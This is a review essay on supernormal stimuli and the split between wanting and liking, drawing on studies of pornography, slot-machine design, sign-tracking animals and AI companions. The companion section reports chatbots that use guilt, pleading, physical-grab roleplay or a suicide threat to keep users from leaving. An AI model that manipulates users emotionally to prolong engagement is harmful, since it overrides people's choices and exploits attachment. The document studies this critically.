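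A 2025 experiment by Alicia McLean appears to support the effect, but it is much weaker evidence than Balzarini's trials because it probably included few heterosexual men. *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 144 adults in relationships watched half an hour of a pornographic, live-action or animated pirate film. Heterosexual men who saw the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive and desirable than those who saw the other films did. The pornographic film had no such effect on women or other groups of men, and it didn't change anyone's reported sexual desire. About two-thirds of the participants were women, and only a little over half of the whole sample was exclusively heterosexual. If the same proportion applied to the men, roughly nine heterosexual men watched each film.

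A lower rating just after a film is also weak evidence on whether pornography replaces sex. It would be more useful to study people who stop watching. In-Mind mentions a small experiment in which people who gave up pornography for three weeks reported more commitment to their partners than people who gave up their favourite food. Food is a good comparison because both groups had to deny themselves something. But participants may have been able to guess what the researchers expected, and feeling more committed doesn't necessarily mean having more sex.

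Park and colleagues describe three American servicemen whose sexual difficulties they attribute to pornography. The first could no longer reach orgasm with his fiancée and preferred a sex toy, which he found more stimulating. He recovered after giving up the toy and watching much less pornography. The second had been watching for more than five hours a day, and his erections returned when he stopped. The third found sex with his wife less stimulating than before and couldn't avoid pornography, though he tried hard. These cases suggest that pornography can displace a partner, but the first man's toy may have mattered more than the pornography, and the second man was drinking while on antidepressants. Alcohol and antidepressants can each cause erectile problems.

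Park and colleagues point to a rise in erectile problems among young men. In 2001–2002, about 13% of European men aged 40 to 80 reported them. In 2011, five years after the first free pornographic video sites appeared, 14% to 28% of men aged 18 to 40 in three European countries did. But researchers who examined the later group found little correlation between how often the men watched pornography and whether they had erectile problems. Park and colleagues reply that this analysis could have missed indirect effects. Still, if pornography had caused most of the rise, frequent viewers would probably have clearly more problems than occasional ones.

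They also cite a study that followed married people from 2006 to 2012. Those who watched more pornography at the start were less satisfied with their marriages and sex lives six years later, especially men who watched at least once a day. This is better evidence than a single survey because the viewing was measured first, but something else about these marriages could still have led to both the viewing and the dissatisfaction.

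### What distress is evidence of

Some people are unhappy about their own viewing, which seems to be more direct evidence that pornography isn't what they want. According to Kampa and colleagues, up to 80% of men in surveys report regular use, and between 1.5% and 15.5% of people describe their use as problematic. That range is wide partly, no doubt, because people differ on what counts as a problem.

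People who disapprove of pornography but watch it anyway report being addicted at lower levels of use than people who don't disapprove. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and the sociologist Samuel Perry have studied this conflict between belief and behaviour, which they call moral incongruence. In *Internet and Pornography Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Awan, Aamir and colleagues (2021) write that the conflict can make even a normal amount of viewing cause distress and preoccupation. Under the World Health Organization's guidance, distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval isn't enough for a diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder.

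Suppose two men each watch pornography for an hour a week and enjoy it equally, but one thinks it's harmless and the other thinks it's a sin. Only the second is likely to tell a researcher, "I don't really want this." He may be sincere, and his wish to stop deserves as much respect as any other preference. But it is a preference about how to behave, and it doesn't imply that he is lonely or that pornography leaves him unsatisfied. A man who missed having a partner might say the same thing, and so might one who craved pornography but no longer enjoyed it.

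If a man is distressed by his pornography use, seeing what happens when he finds a partner would help show whether he mainly misses having one or objects to pornography on moral grounds. If he mainly misses a partner, his distress should ease, even if he still disapproves of pornography. If his objection is moral, the distress may get worse, because watching now also feels like a betrayal.

The same problem affects research on patients, since people who disapprove of pornography are presumably more likely to seek treatment than others who use it as much. *The Proof of the Pudding Is in the Tasting* reports, however, that the men in the Gola group's 2017 experiment were similar to the comparison group in religiosity, age, income and sexual contact with partners. Religious belief alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in their brains, though people can also disapprove of pornography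 for non-religious reasons.

### Aroused without being fooled

People who watch pornography know that no partner is in the room, but they are aroused anyway. A male beetle that tries to mate with a bottle, by contrast, may be unable to tell that it isn't a female. Since the viewers' arousal doesn't depend on a false belief, telling them that the people are only on a screen wouldn't correct any mistake. Their arousal resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

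Unlike arousal, however, searching for a film is a choice. The search takes several steps and often begins before any sexual image is in view. If someone does this regularly, knows what is missing and is content afterwards, that is good evidence that they want sexual pleasure for itself, much as the buyer of a diet drink wants sweetness. Papineau's rule, that a desire is for the effect selection favoured, implies that this person has failed to get what they wanted every time, but it is hard to see why they would accept that.

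A viewer who knows that no partner is present may still not know something else relevant, such as whether the habit will affect a relationship in a year's time. Viewers may also fail to act on what they know, as with the serviceman who tried to stop and couldn't. His searching is evidence that he felt a strong pull towards pornography, but much weaker evidence that he wanted it on reflection.

Viewers' choices give less evidence that they want reproduction than that they want any other good a mate could bring. No one expects a film to lead to children, and many people use contraception when they have a partner. The strongest evidence is for sexual pleasure, because viewers skip through films and switch to others to find what arouses them. For many, the picture is only part of the pleasure. *Visual Sexual Stimuli—Cue or Reward?* describes a 1976 experiment in which 24.5% of heterosexual men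 masturbated on the day they saw sexual images in a laboratory, compared with 12.5% on other days.

We can learn much less about intimacy from people's choices. A person who watches pornography when no partner is available shows only that they prefer it to going without. People also give different reasons for using pornography. In *Exploring the Intersection of Hegemonic Masculinity, Sexuality, and Addiction in Men*, which draws on interviews with 14 men with addictions, one man calls it a source of pleasure. Another likes it because it motivates him for sexual activity, and he sometimes tries what he has seen. A third finds it easier than pursuing a woman. Of 434 men in a survey that Park and colleagues cite, 20.3% said they used pornography partly to maintain arousal with a partner.

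A man who finds pornography easier than dating might prefer a partner if finding one took no effort and carried no risk of rejection, or he might not want one at all. His viewing doesn't show which is true. It also doesn't show whether he would accept an imitation of intimacy, because a film, unlike an erotic chatbot, can't respond to him.

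## Slot machines, and animals that choose the signal over the food

People who play a modern slot machine can lose money on a spin and believe they have won, whereas viewers of pornography know what is missing. The cues are matching symbols, flashing lines and music, and the good they seem to indicate is winning money. Psychologists have put animals in simpler versions of this situation, with food or salt in place of money. Much of the evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes from such experiments.

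### How a loss comes to sound like a win

A random number generator, not the spinning reels, decides the result of a modern slot machine. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) explains that the generator runs through about 4.3 billion values, at roughly a thousand a second. When someone bets, the machine takes the current value and displays the reel positions that correspond to it. Practice can't improve a player's chances, and the result of one spin doesn't help predict the next.

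Older machines had three reels and a single line on which the symbols had to match. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) studied Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a game with five video reels showing three symbols each. Players can bet on up to 15 lines that run straight or zigzag across the screen, and they win a prize for three matching symbols starting from the left end of a line. A player who bets on many lines often wins a prize on one while losing the stakes on all the others.

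Suppose a player on a similar machine bets 1.00 by putting 0.05 on each of 20 lines. One line pays 0.30 and the other 19 pay nothing, so the player loses 0.70. But a coloured line joins the matching symbols, and a counter labelled "win" chimes as it runs up to 0.30. If nothing had matched, the player would have lost 1.00 in near silence. Dixon and colleagues call the noisy outcome a loss disguised as a win.

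They obtained the design documents for Lobstermania through a freedom of information request and worked through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes. The table counts a spin that returns exactly the stake as a win.

| Lines played | Wins | Disguised losses | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

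When a player bets on one line, the winning sounds play about once in twenty spins, and only when the player has at least broken even. With 15 lines, they play about once in three spins, but 56% of them follow a loss. The sounds still give some information about the result, because a player who hears them has a 44% chance of having won, compared with 14% before the reels stop.

According to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, players tend to bet on as many lines as they can, and at least some later count disguised losses as wins. Designers understand the effect. Dixon and colleagues quote Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming, who told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that "positive reinforcement hides loss". In Garrabrant's terms, disguising losses this way is an adversarial failure, like the trader's dyed fruit.

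Dixon and colleagues had 46 students, who hadn't played a casino slot machine in the past year, play Lobstermania on all 15 lines. They measured sweating at the fingertips, a sign of arousal, just after each spin. The 40 students with usable recordings sweated about as much after disguised losses as after real wins, and more after either than after ordinary losses. Their hearts briefly slowed more after real wins than after losses of either kind. The sweating doesn't establish that the students enjoyed the disguised losses or thought they had won, and they were gambling with the researchers' money.

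Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, got closer to that question by having people play two versions of a simulated machine that differed in sound but not in payouts. One played the usual cheerful sounds after disguised losses, and the other played a negative sound after every loss, disguised or not. Players normally pause longer after a win before they spin again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like their pauses after ordinary losses, and in some conditions they also gave lower estimates of how often they had won. The lower estimates suggest that the usual sounds mislead some players about money, which is a mistake by their own standards if they want money. The pauses are harder to interpret, because a person might also spin again sooner to get past an unpleasant noise.

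### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon where three cherries would have paid. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) studied near misses with a two-reel game in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*. Either the participant or the computer picked one of six pictures on the left reel, and then the right reel spun. The participant won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same picture, which happened on a sixth of the spins. On a third of the spins the matching picture stopped one place away, a near miss, and on the remaining half it stopped further away.

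The 40 participants rated how pleased they were with each result and how much they wanted to continue. When they picked the picture themselves, near misses pleased them less than other losses but made them keener to go on. This effect came mainly from spins where the picture passed through the winning position and stopped just beyond it. Near misses didn't make them keener when the computer picked the picture.

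Clark and colleagues also scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers. Near misses produced more activity than other losses in the ventral striatum and the insula, areas that also responded to wins. The striatum responded regardless of who had picked the picture, so its response can't fully explain why people wanted to go on. Clark and colleagues suggest that gambling games exploit a way of learning that evolved for skills. Someone practising archery is right to be encouraged by an arrow that lands next to the target, because it shows their aim is improving. Playing a slot machine takes no skill, but players can more easily feel that it does when they have chosen the picture themselves.

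Many researchers have concluded that near misses keep people at the machine. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, for example, says it is known that people play for longer when near misses occur on 30% of spins than when they occur on 15% or 45%. Pisklak and colleagues traced this claim to a 2001 experiment by Kassinove and Schare, in which participants could keep playing after the wins had stopped. After that point, participants who had seen near misses on 30% of spins played about 10 spins on average, and the others played about 6 or 7. But individuals varied so much that a few very persistent people could have produced the difference. The near misses had also stopped along with the wins, so participants saw none during the spins being counted.

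Another frequently cited experiment, by Côté and colleagues in 2003, had a different flaw. It began with twelve near misses and nine wins, and every win came immediately after a near miss, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, which is never true in a casino. Pisklak and colleagues also mention records from 36 people playing electronic roulette in a real casino, which showed no sign that near misses led them to play for longer or place more bets.

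Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. Students played a simple game with three coloured circles in place of symbols, and after 300 plays the wins stopped without warning. For some students, near misses replaced the wins. For the others, the wins were replaced by losses in which the mismatch came first, so they were never close to winning. Among the 178 students who reached that point, the two groups didn't differ reliably in how long they kept playing. Neither did pigeons in two similar experiments with eight birds each. According to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, pigeons that can choose between two such games even tend to avoid the one with near misses.

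Pisklak and colleagues taught pigeons that a circle of one colour signalled food and a circle of another colour signalled none. The birds pecked almost exclusively at the food colour, although pecking it achieved nothing. But when the food stopped, birds that saw this colour on 80% of trials worked no longer than when they saw it on 20%. This kind of test may therefore be unable to detect the influence of near misses, since even a signal that clearly attracted the birds didn't prolong their efforts. That would make both the earlier positive results and the failures to repeat them less trustworthy. There is good evidence that near misses arouse people and increase their reported urge to play, but little evidence that they make people play for longer.

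### Rats at the lever and rats at the tray

Some rats, like the pigeons that pecked at the coloured circle, are drawn to the signal itself. In the usual experiment a metal lever slides into the cage for eight seconds, and then food arrives in a tray somewhere else, whether or not the rat has pressed the lever. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and go for the food only when the lever withdraws. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray as soon as the lever appears and wait there.

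In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) compared two lines of rats after 20 generations of selective breeding. Rats in one line, the sign-trackers, consistently go to the lever, while rats in the other go to the tray. Both lines learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. The rats could then poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. Both lines did this, but the lever was a stronger reward for the sign-trackers.

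The two lines also differed in when they released dopamine. As training went on, the sign-trackers released more when the lever appeared and less when the food came. The goal-trackers kept releasing it for the food. Flagel and colleagues gave other rats a dopamine-blocking drug during seven training sessions, then tested them without it in the eighth. The goal-trackers went to the tray as if they had never had the drug, but the sign-trackers hadn't learned to go to the lever. It seems that a rat can learn what a cue predicts without dopamine but needs dopamine to become attracted to the cue.

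This is a problem for the theory that dopamine signals prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* points out that if the theory were right, the dopamine response should have shifted from the food to the lever in both kinds of rat, since both had learned that the lever predicted food. The results fit better with Berridge and Robinson's theory that dopamine makes a cue attractive.

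The sign-trackers lost nothing by visiting the lever, because the food came anyway, so their behaviour doesn't show that they preferred the lever to food. Sign-tracking also depends on the cue, not just the rat. In Roughley and Killcross (2019), *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, rats that could learn either response approached the cue when it was a lever but went to the tray when it was a clicking sound, perhaps because a sound isn't an object they can chew.

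A better test of what sign-trackers want is to make the food unappealing, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats still approach the lever after the food has lost its value, but go to the tray less readily. This would mean that the cue had come to attract the rats whether or not they wanted the food. However, *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that other researchers have disputed the finding.

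### Pigeons that give up food for a signal

Pigeons will choose an option that signals whether food is coming, even when it gives them less food. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes the standard procedure, in which a hungry bird chooses between two options. One gives food on 20% of trials, and a signal immediately after the choice shows whether food will come after the ten-second wait, though the bird can no longer change its choice. The other gives food on 50% of trials, but its signals don't show whether food will come.

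In a 2010 experiment with these odds, eight pigeons chose the informative option 97% of the time by the twelfth session. The experimenters later changed its signals so that each one led to food on 20% of trials. The option gave as much food as before, but its signals no longer indicated whether food was coming, and the birds' preference for it fell to 12%. The original signals must therefore have attracted them. Starlings, macaques, rats and human gamblers have made similar choices.

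Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022) give two explanations in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*. Animals may find information rewarding in itself, because it usually helps them in the wild. Or the signal for food may have become rewarding through its association with food, as money does for people, while the signal for no food deters animals much less than the food signal attracts them.

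The two explanations predict different preferences as the chance of food changes. If food comes with probability *p*, a perfect signal removes −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits of uncertainty. This is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is 0.5, and is 0.54 bits both when food is rare (12.5%) and when it is common (87.5%). In 1999 Roper and Zentall gave pigeons two options that gave food equally often, only one of which signalled whether food was coming. The birds chose that option 98% of the time when food was rare but only 68% when it was common. If they had wanted information for its own sake, the two figures should have been about the same.

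Other experiments kept only one of the two signals. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons didn't keep working when the only signal was the one for no food, though it removes just as much uncertainty as the signal for food. They also describe monkeys that give up water to learn in advance how much water is coming, so some species may value information more than pigeons do.

According to *Inhibition and paradoxical choice*, most accounts of the pigeons' choice propose that the birds ignore the signal for no food. A bird that did this would in effect compare a signal that always brings food with signals that bring it half the time, and choose the former. It would be trying to get food but choosing badly, so the experiment wouldn't show that pigeons prefer a signal to food. A gambler who remembers the wins and forgets the losses makes a similar mistake.

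### The salt that rats had always hated

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a signal that had only ever gone with something disgusting, unlike the signals in the experiments described so far, which had always gone with something the animal liked. Whenever a certain lever appeared, they squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into a rat's mouth through a tube. A different lever signaled sugar. After at least 50 pairings of levers and tastes, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

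The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that made them short of sodium, a state they had probably never been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared with no salt. The rats went to it at once, sniffed it and nibbled it, although the salt had always tasted horrible to them. They showed no new interest in a third lever that had never predicted anything. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

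If cues attracted animals only because of remembered rewards, the rats should have avoided the lever until they had tasted the salt again and liked it. Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. The pull of a cue, leaving out the value of later events, is *r* + log *κ*, where *r* is what the animal has learned about the cue and *κ* reflects its bodily state. Suppose *r* is −2 for the salt lever. Normally *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull is −2 and the rat retreats. If a lack of sodium raises *κ* to 55, its logarithm is about 4 and the pull becomes about +2, with no new learning.

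On its own, the formula would make the third lever, with an *r* of 0, even more attractive than the salt lever, so *κ* has to rise only for cues connected with salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the salt lever brought back a memory of the salty taste, and that the deprived brain gave this taste a new value.

Anyone who had watched the rats avoid the lever 50 times would have expected them to avoid it again the next day. Instead they went to it, because they needed sodium, which the lever had always signalled. Their wanting followed the good behind the cue more closely than their past experience with the lever did.

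### Does wanting come apart from liking?

Robinson and Berridge showed that wanting can differ from past liking, but not that it can differ from present liking. When the salt lever appeared, over 80% of the deprived rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste something sweet. When they tasted the salt again, they reacted as if it were pleasant, so their liking had changed along with their wanting. The sign-tracking experiments separate attraction from prediction, but they didn't measure pleasure. The pigeons' choices may reflect a poor estimate of how much food to expect.

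More direct evidence comes from animals with little dopamine. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier research and added a new study of rats whose dopamine they had depleted. They concluded that dopamine makes a reward attractive, but isn't responsible for the pleasure of it or for learning about it. In people, reducing dopamine doesn't consistently weaken the high they report from drugs.

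In Clark's experiment, people liked near misses less than other losses but wanted to continue more after them, so liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. The men in Gola's experiment, who responded unusually strongly to symbols for erotic pictures but not to the pictures, fit the same pattern. Neither case is conclusive. Someone annoyed by a near miss might want another spin for the ordinary reason that they think they are getting better at the game.

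One objection is that researchers can't ask a rat whether it enjoys something, so they have to infer pleasure from its face and tongue. Another is that dopamine's role seems to vary with the appetite. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, had no effect on rats' appetite for salt. This is a problem for an explanation of the salt lever that relies on dopamine there, though Robinson and Berridge found increased activity in several connected areas. The evidence for a distinction between wanting and liking is still fairly strong, and the distinction doesn't depend on dopamine being the whole mechanism. It implies that how strongly a gambler is drawn to a machine is a poor measure of how much they enjoy it, but it doesn't establish what the gambler wants.

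### Money, learning to predict, or relief

If players want money, the machine's sounds are a bad proxy for it, and accurate information about payouts should change what they do, but that information is hard to get. Harrigan and Dixon studied the design documents of slot machines in Ontario and found that two machines that look identical can pay back very different shares of what players stake. If someone bets 1.00 every six seconds, or 600 times an hour, a machine that returns 95% of stakes costs them 30 an hour on average, and one that returns 90% costs them 60. Moving to the cheaper machine after learning this would show that a player cares about money, though they might still be paying for something else.

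Clark and colleagues note that gamblers widely accept that the house always wins, so many of them must expect to lose over time. For Pisklak's students, by contrast, each play cost 5 cents and won 40 cents a fifth of the time, an average gain of 3 cents, but 40% of them left before the wins stopped. The comparison with a casino is loose, because the sums were tiny and the coloured circles were dull. Still, some students left a dull game that was making them money, while casino players keep playing exciting games that lose them money.

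Players may instead want to learn to predict or control something. Getting better at a task is satisfying, and for most of human history the feeling of getting better usually went with real improvement. A near miss would then be a cue for progress, which the machine would supply even though no progress is possible. Near misses encouraged people only when they had picked the picture themselves, which supports this idea. If it is right, players who really understand that the outcomes are random should lose interest, and any who carry on must want something else.

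Schüll's interviews with heavy gamblers in Las Vegas suggest what that could be. In *Addiction by Design* (2012) she describes people who play to reach a state of absorption they call the zone, where their worries and even their sense of time fade. One woman told her that she played to keep playing, not to win, so she put her winnings back into the machine. Psychologists have since called this absorption "dark flow", and *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* links it to depression, which would make sense if people use it to escape a low mood.

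For these players, disguised losses may serve a different purpose, which is to keep them absorbed. Each one returns part of the stake, so the money lasts longer, and it breaks up the long runs of silent losses that could interrupt the absorption. A player who wants relief and gets it has what they wanted, not a failed proxy for it, and telling them that the last "win" was a loss of 0.70 would correct a belief that hardly matters to them.

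We can't tell from the interviews how common this is. Schüll talked mainly to people with serious gambling problems, and someone who has lost a lot may find it easier to say that they never cared about winning. Researchers could test that claim by offering such players the same machine with the same sounds but no money. If they were content with it, absorption would be enough to keep them playing. If they found it boring, they might still not care about winning, because the risk of losing may be part of what holds their attention.

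Getting relief also doesn't mean that the player is better off or would choose it on reflection. Some gamblers sign self-exclusion agreements that bar them from casinos. This is hard to explain if their gambling already reflects their considered preferences, as it does in Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction. Relief may itself be a cue, since for most of human history people probably felt it when a danger had passed. A slot machine can provide the feeling while the danger remains, and if the player's main worry is debt, the money they lose adds to it.

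## AI companions and models trained on approval

AI companions are chatbots, such as Replika and Character.ai, that companies build for lasting emotional relationships. Unlike a slot machine, which plays the same sounds to everyone, they respond to what each user has just written. They supply cues that used to show that somebody cared, such as prompt replies, sympathy, approval and interest in how the day went. The good behind those cues was a friend, relative or partner who would share food, help during an illness or take one's side in a quarrel. A chatbot can do a little of what a friend does, such as giving advice, so it is closer to the doughnut, which supplies some of the good behind its cue, than to the plaster egg, which supplies none.

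### Stronger than which natural bond?

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users become attached to AI companions in the sense psychologists first applied to infants and their parents. People who are attached to someone try to stay close to them, suffer when separated, turn to them for comfort and feel secure enough to explore. De Freitas finds signs of all four in users of AI companions, though the evidence for the last is the weakest.

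AI companions combine features that other objects of attachment have only in part. Friends and partners understand and approve of us, but they aren't always available and they sometimes judge. Pets are available and don't judge, but they offer less empathy. Companions are always available, seem to understand, approve reliably and don't criticise. Some also seem to need care, which appeals to people's urge to give it as well as their wish to receive it. A user who leaves one of these companions loses a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need.

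"Hyper" suggests something stronger than the natural version, and the evidence for that is mixed. De Freitas and others surveyed regular Replika users, who felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. As regular users, they may have had fewer close friends than most people to begin with. Users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't design for companionship, felt less close to it than to any of the people they rated.

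### What happens at goodbye

Many companion apps earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a language model play the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Two of them checked each reply to the goodbye for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or a character grabbing the user's wrist.

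"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" found manipulative replies to users' goodbyes in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. A public benefit corporation runs it to improve users' wellbeing, and its result shows that companions can evidently be built without this behavior.

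In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
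| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained neither. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite, as they would be with a person. The extra minutes are therefore poor evidence that people wanted to stay.

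Guilt didn't explain the effect either, and the plea of need worked least well, which counts against the idea that companions keep people talking by appealing to their urge to give care. De Freitas and colleagues reply that guilt usually requires an established relationship, and their participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Their chatbots had asked for care and begged for love, and one had produced a suicide threat when its user suggested breaking up. The interviews confirm that such appeals occur in longer relationships, but interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how common or effective the appeals are.

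Some companion apps also use older methods, such as slot-machine games. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular companions and found these games in one, Linky.

### Five doses of warmth

If warmth is the cue, how much of it do people want? In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the warmth of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model whose internal workings researchers can alter. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, shifts the model's writing in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues made a vector for relationship-seeking, which included humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They multiplied it by numbers from −1 to +1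 to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm, with the unaltered model at zero. In a preliminary test, 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking rose steadily with the multiplier and that the writing remained coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults representative of the British population talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, using a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference.

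More warmth drew a stronger response only up to a point. Ratings of how engaging the model was, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at +0.5 and were lower at +1, the warmest version. The gull chicks' preference for thicker rods had a limit too. Such a limit doesn't rule out a supernormal stimulus, which only has to draw a stronger response than the natural one. But this trial included no human friend for comparison, so it can't show that even the best-liked version was supernormal.

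Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme warmth puts people off because it exceeds what they expect from a machine, much as an almost human robot face can be disturbing. If so, knowing that they are talking to a machine limits how strongly people respond to the cue. Apparently nothing similar limited the response of the beetles that tried to mate with bottles. A company that wanted the most appealing chatbot would aim for the level of warmth people like most, which is below the extreme. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical model from 2025 was equivalent to about +0.3.

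The advantage of warmth also shrank over time. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Boredom with warmth seems to explain only about half of this change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more. People never found the warm versions more helpful.

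Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, which the researchers called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with warmer models, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, participants felt less understood by the AI over time. People who had used warm versions also ended the month wanting future AI companionship about 6 points more than those who had used cold ones.

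Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, which also seems to occur in some gamblers. But sadness at parting measures wanting only indirectly, and people can be sorry to lose something that no longer excites them. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but people with warm versions were no more likely to do so than people with cold ones. About 23% of people grew more attached to the AI while liking it less, but 45% grew more attached and liked it more. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would grow more attached while liking the AI less.

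None of this brought a discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. Conversations with warm versions improved mood slightly more than conversations with cold ones, but the improvement shrank over the month. The warm and cold groups ended up the same on scales of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and differed by a negligible 0.04 standard deviations on loneliness and social connection. People who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Everyone in the main trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show what they would have gained from talking to friends. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people between the month-long trial and the single conversation.

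The warm versions also changed users' beliefs. Users rated them 14 points higher on being like a friend and became about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, though most still doubted it. This complicates the test of whether people want a cue once they know the good is missing, because a month of talking to a warm chatbot, unlike drinking diet cola, made people slightly more likely to believe that the good was there.

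### Relief today and loneliness in a fortnight

Other studies have found that companions do relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot every day for a week reported being about 7.6 points less lonely after each conversation than before it. According to De Freitas, one of the researchers, the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube, mainly because people felt heard. The relief didn't build up from one day to the next. Participants also underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so people's choices could understate the value of a companion as well as overstate it.

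In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) studied 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. Each student texted a chatbot called Sam, texted another first-year student or wrote a short journal entry every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who had texted a person were less lonely at the end. Texting Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although it left students in a better mood than journaling.

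Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so on this cue the chatbot surpassed the natural stimulus. But after the study ended, the students with a human partner were the most likely to continue. De Freitas objects that these students had met their partner briefly in person and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. New students also have many chances to make friends, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might do more for isolated people, such as the elderly.

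The two findings are compatible because the first concerns loneliness right after a conversation and the second concerns loneliness after two weeks. Dunn's colleague Dunigan Folk suggested to 404 Media that chatbots could be "social junk food", pleasant in the moment but less nourishing than people. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults, reported that turning to chatbots for companionship predicted loneliness and that loneliness predicted turning to chatbots. Folk warned against calling this a spiral, because something else in people's lives could have made them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

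Li suspects that Sam lacked the chance to give something back. Students were more likely to return a person's empathy than the chatbot's, and looking after someone makes people feel that they matter. A company could try to meet this objection by having its companion ask for care, as some already do. That would give users a sign that they were needed, though no one would actually need them.

Chatbots may also keep people apart without offering any affection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person than those who stopped for one day, and their loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more, a small effect. But 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and some asked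 friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. AI may therefore have reduced their contact with others because it was convenient, rather than because it gave a false sign of friendship.

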